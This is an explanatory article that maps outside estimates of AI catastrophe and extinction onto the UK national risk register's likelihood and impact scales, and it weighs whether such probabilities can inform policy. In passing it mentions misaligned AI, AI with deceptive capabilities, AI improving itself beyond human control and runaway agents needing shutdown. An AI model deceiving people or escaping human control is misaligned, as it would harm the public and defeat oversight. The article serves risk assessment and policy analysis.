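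GO-Science published new scenarios in June 2026, developed with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. It now considers that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if the government does not intervene. In one of the five main scenarios, "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and misaligned systems pose severe risks while countries race each other and neglect safety. The closest equivalent in the earlier set was the superintelligence wildcard, so the update gives extreme progress a more central place. GO-Science did not assess how likely each scenario is, which it treated as out of scope. Like the 2023 papers, the update is not a statement of policy.

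On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, but did not express this risk as a percentage. He plans to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

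## Where independent estimates of AI catastrophe would fall on the register's scale

The UK government has not published a likelihood or impact score for an AI catastrophe. Researchers and forecasters outside government have published many probability estimates, and simple arithmetic shows roughly where these would fall on the register's scale. The results are illustrative and have no official standing.

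Most of the estimates cover several decades or a century, while the register covers five years for non-malicious risks. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to 1 − (1 − *P*)^(5/*T*) over five years. If the estimate is 10% over a century, for example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 for 100 years and 0.9^0.05, or about 0.995, for five years. The five-year risk is therefore about 0.5%, which gives a likelihood score of 2. The bands are so wide that any estimate between about 4% and 18% over a century gives the same score, and an estimate would have to exceed 64% to score 4.

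### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

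The answers depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.08% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then, and at 1% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. That date was about four and a half years away, so the five-year equivalents are 0.09% and 1.1%, which give scores of 1 and 3. To choose a single score, an official would first have to judge how likely each pace of progress was.

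The institute also asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. A quarter of the experts' 62% is about 15%, which gives a likelihood score of 4. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyber attack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. But the question covered harm anywhere in the world, so the chance of this much harm in the UK is lower.

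*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures for catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. The researchers consulted 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers.

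For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the mean estimate was 21.5% by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. For misaligned AI, the figures were about 17% and 9%. These estimates already cover five years, so they need no conversion, and all four give a likelihood score of 4. With precautions, all 24 risks in the study would score 4, so the register's scale could not rank them.

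These figures include events that fall far short of extinction or mass death, such as a cyber attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. The smaller event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey has the same financial threshold, which may be why the two results are fairly close. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each person rated only the risks they knew about.

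### Earlier estimates and a personal forecast

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. His estimate is the 10% in the worked example, where it scores 2.

The question about AI extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was narrower, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions, argued in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median of 0.38% by 2100 among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Over five years, the superforecasters' figure becomes about 0.02%, which scores 1,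 and the AI experts' figure becomes just under 0.2%, on the border between 1 and 2.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute selected 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The first estimate scores 3 on the register's scale and the second scores 1.

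A much larger survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is harder to use. It collected predictions from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and its best-known results on extinction are a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) makes clear that the question behind those figures had no time limit, so nobody can convert them to a five-year probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for another question, which specified 100 years. That converts to about 0.8% over five years, a score of 2. A few very high answers can raise a mean considerably, but a typical answer of only 4% would still have scored 2.

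Published lists of well-known individual estimates also usually omit the period each estimate covers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10–25%.

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He presented the number as his personal view in a post quoted by Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* (2026). Converted to a five-year period, his estimate is just over 5%, which scores 4 on the register's scale.

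| Estimate | Outcome | Stated probability | Over five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.09% | 1 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% by 2030 | 1.1% | 3 |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar | 21.5% by 2030 | 21.5% | 4 |
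| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 5.1% | 4 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction | 14.4% in 100 years | 0.8% | 2 |
| Worried group in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 1.4% | 3 |
| Sceptical group in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.008% | 1 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% by 2100 | 0.2% | 1 or 2 |
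| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 10% in 100 years | 0.5% | 2 |

### How much the timing matters

The conversion spreads the risk evenly over the period, though hardly anyone who makes these estimates thinks it is even. If all of Ord's 10% risk fell within the next 20 years, the five-year probability would be about 2.6%, and the score would rise from 2 to 3.

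Participants in the 2022 tournament also gave figures for 2030, which show whether they thought the risk was constant. If they had, their answers for 2100 would imply about a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2030 for superforecasters and 0.3% for AI experts. Their actual answers were 0.0001% and 0.02%, about 400 times and 16 times lower, so both groups evidently expected most of the danger to come later. On these short-term figures, both groups score 1, and the experts are no longer near a border between scores.

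In the 2026 survey, by contrast, the conversion understates the near-term risk if progress is rapid. In that case, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, which converts to 0.7% over five years, but the median estimate for 2030 gives 1.1%.

There is some reason to doubt the low short-term figures from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's early predictions with events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. People who expected powerful AI to arrive late would put little of the risk before 2030. But the institute found no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so the results so far do not settle which group's extinction estimates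 are more accurate.

Hubinger's score could also easily fall from 4 to 3. A ten-year estimate has to exceed 9.75% to score 4, and "over 10%" is only just above that. If three-quarters of a 10% risk fell in the second half of the decade, the risk in the first five years would be 2.5% and the score would be 3. The score would also be 3 if officials classed a hostile AI system as a malicious risk and assessed it over two years, because the probability would then be about 2%.

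### What an impact score of 5 hides

The impact score is much easier to predict. Any of the extinction scenarios would score 5, the same as an accident that killed 1,001 people in the UK. If the bands for deaths kept rising about fivefold at each step, the death of everyone in the UK, about 68 million people, would score 11.

This matters when someone compares two dots on the matrix. A scenario with a 10% chance of killing 1,100 people in the UK has a likelihood score of 4, an impact score of 5, and 110 expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.02% chance of extinction has the same impact score but a likelihood score of only 1, so it looks much less serious. Yet multiplying the unrounded probability by the UK population gives more than 16,000 expected deaths, about 150 times as many.

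That comparison is only as reliable as the probability it uses. Using the superforecasters' direct figure for 2030 lowers the expected number of deaths over five years from more than 16,000 to about 40. An extra impact band for extinction would show the size of the harm, but planners would still not know which of those two numbers to believe.

Ord and others also fear losses beyond deaths. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and a permanent loss of human control could ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. None of the register's seven dimensions measures these losses to humanity's future.

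### Would the worst-case rule exclude extinction?

Extinction might never be scored, depending on how the reasonable worst case is defined. The UK government's 2026 guide excludes "highly unlikely extremes", so an official could leave out extinction only if it were highly unlikely as well as extreme. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, excludes "extreme or implausible variations". Under that wording, an official could leave out extinction simply because it is extreme.

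Neither document gives a number for this cut-off. It cannot be the 10–20% that Annex B defines as "highly unlikely", because that would exclude most of the scenarios already in the register. An older official document, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), appears to give the grounds for leaving a risk out of the NSRA. One is that the worst-case scenario has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years.

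Most of the estimates would pass that test easily. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 works out to about 1 in 10,000 over two years if the risk is constant. But their direct figure for 2030 works out to about 1 in 4 million, which would fail the test. The same document also lists a lack of evidence as a ground for exclusion, and officials could use that ground without deciding how likely the risk is.

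Even if extinction qualified, a risk owner looking for the worst plausible AI emergency might well choose a much milder scenario, which would be reasonable given the estimates in the 2026 survey. There, the smaller AI disaster was roughly 15 times as likely in the next few years as one that killed a tenth of humanity, even assuming rapid progress, and nearly 200 times as likely assuming slow progress.

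This could move AI up the matrix. A scenario in which AI agents disable hospitals and more than 1,000 people die would have the same impact score as extinction and probably a higher likelihood. A dot in the top right corner would then not show the chance of extinction, but readers could easily mistake it for an official estimate of that chance.

### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

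Narayanan, who commented on the government's 2023 discussion paper, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. They accept that people can put a probability on a unique event, but object that nobody has given a sound basis for the probabilities of extinction from AI.

An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligent machine. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that connects size with frequency. There is no comparable theory for AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the judgements of well-informed people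 differed by a factor of 100 or more. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton calls estimates like his own "a wild guess".

A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. This is a problem for scoring AI extinction, because likelihood scores 1 and 2 both lie entirely below 1%, and several of the estimates fall there.

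They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or forecast them. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply average researchers' answers and to choose policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. They also say governments should not restrict AI development based on a guess. Saeri and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of their own survey, pointing out that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action.

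In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman replies that everyone who makes policy is forecasting anyway. She worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in the question, but her point does not depend on that. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" makes a claim about its likelihood in words that different readers will understand differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. To make that claim, Narayanan and Kapoor must have some model of the future, even if they have not put numbers on it.

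She adds that changes in forecasts are also useful. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. That is a good record on one question, but it does not answer the main objection, because human extinction, unlike war, has no precedent.

Hickman is right that leaving the numbers out does not avoid the judgement. If officials exclude extinction because it is highly unlikely, they have made an estimate that the public cannot check. If they exclude it for lack of evidence, they still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for cheap measures that would be worth having anyway, such as a plan for shutting down a runaway AI agent, but helps less with expensive measures that make sense only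 if the risk is large.

But that doesn't mean the existing numbers are good enough to set a score. Reasonable choices of source and timing put extinction anywhere from 1 to 4 on the likelihood scale, and averaging those scores would only hide the disagreement.

The smaller AI disaster is a better candidate for a score because forecasters disagree less about it. The two groups in the 2026 survey put the probability of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62% and 70%, whereas the experts in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of extinction eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Analysts can also compare the smaller disaster with past cyber attacks and IT failures, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker in this case.
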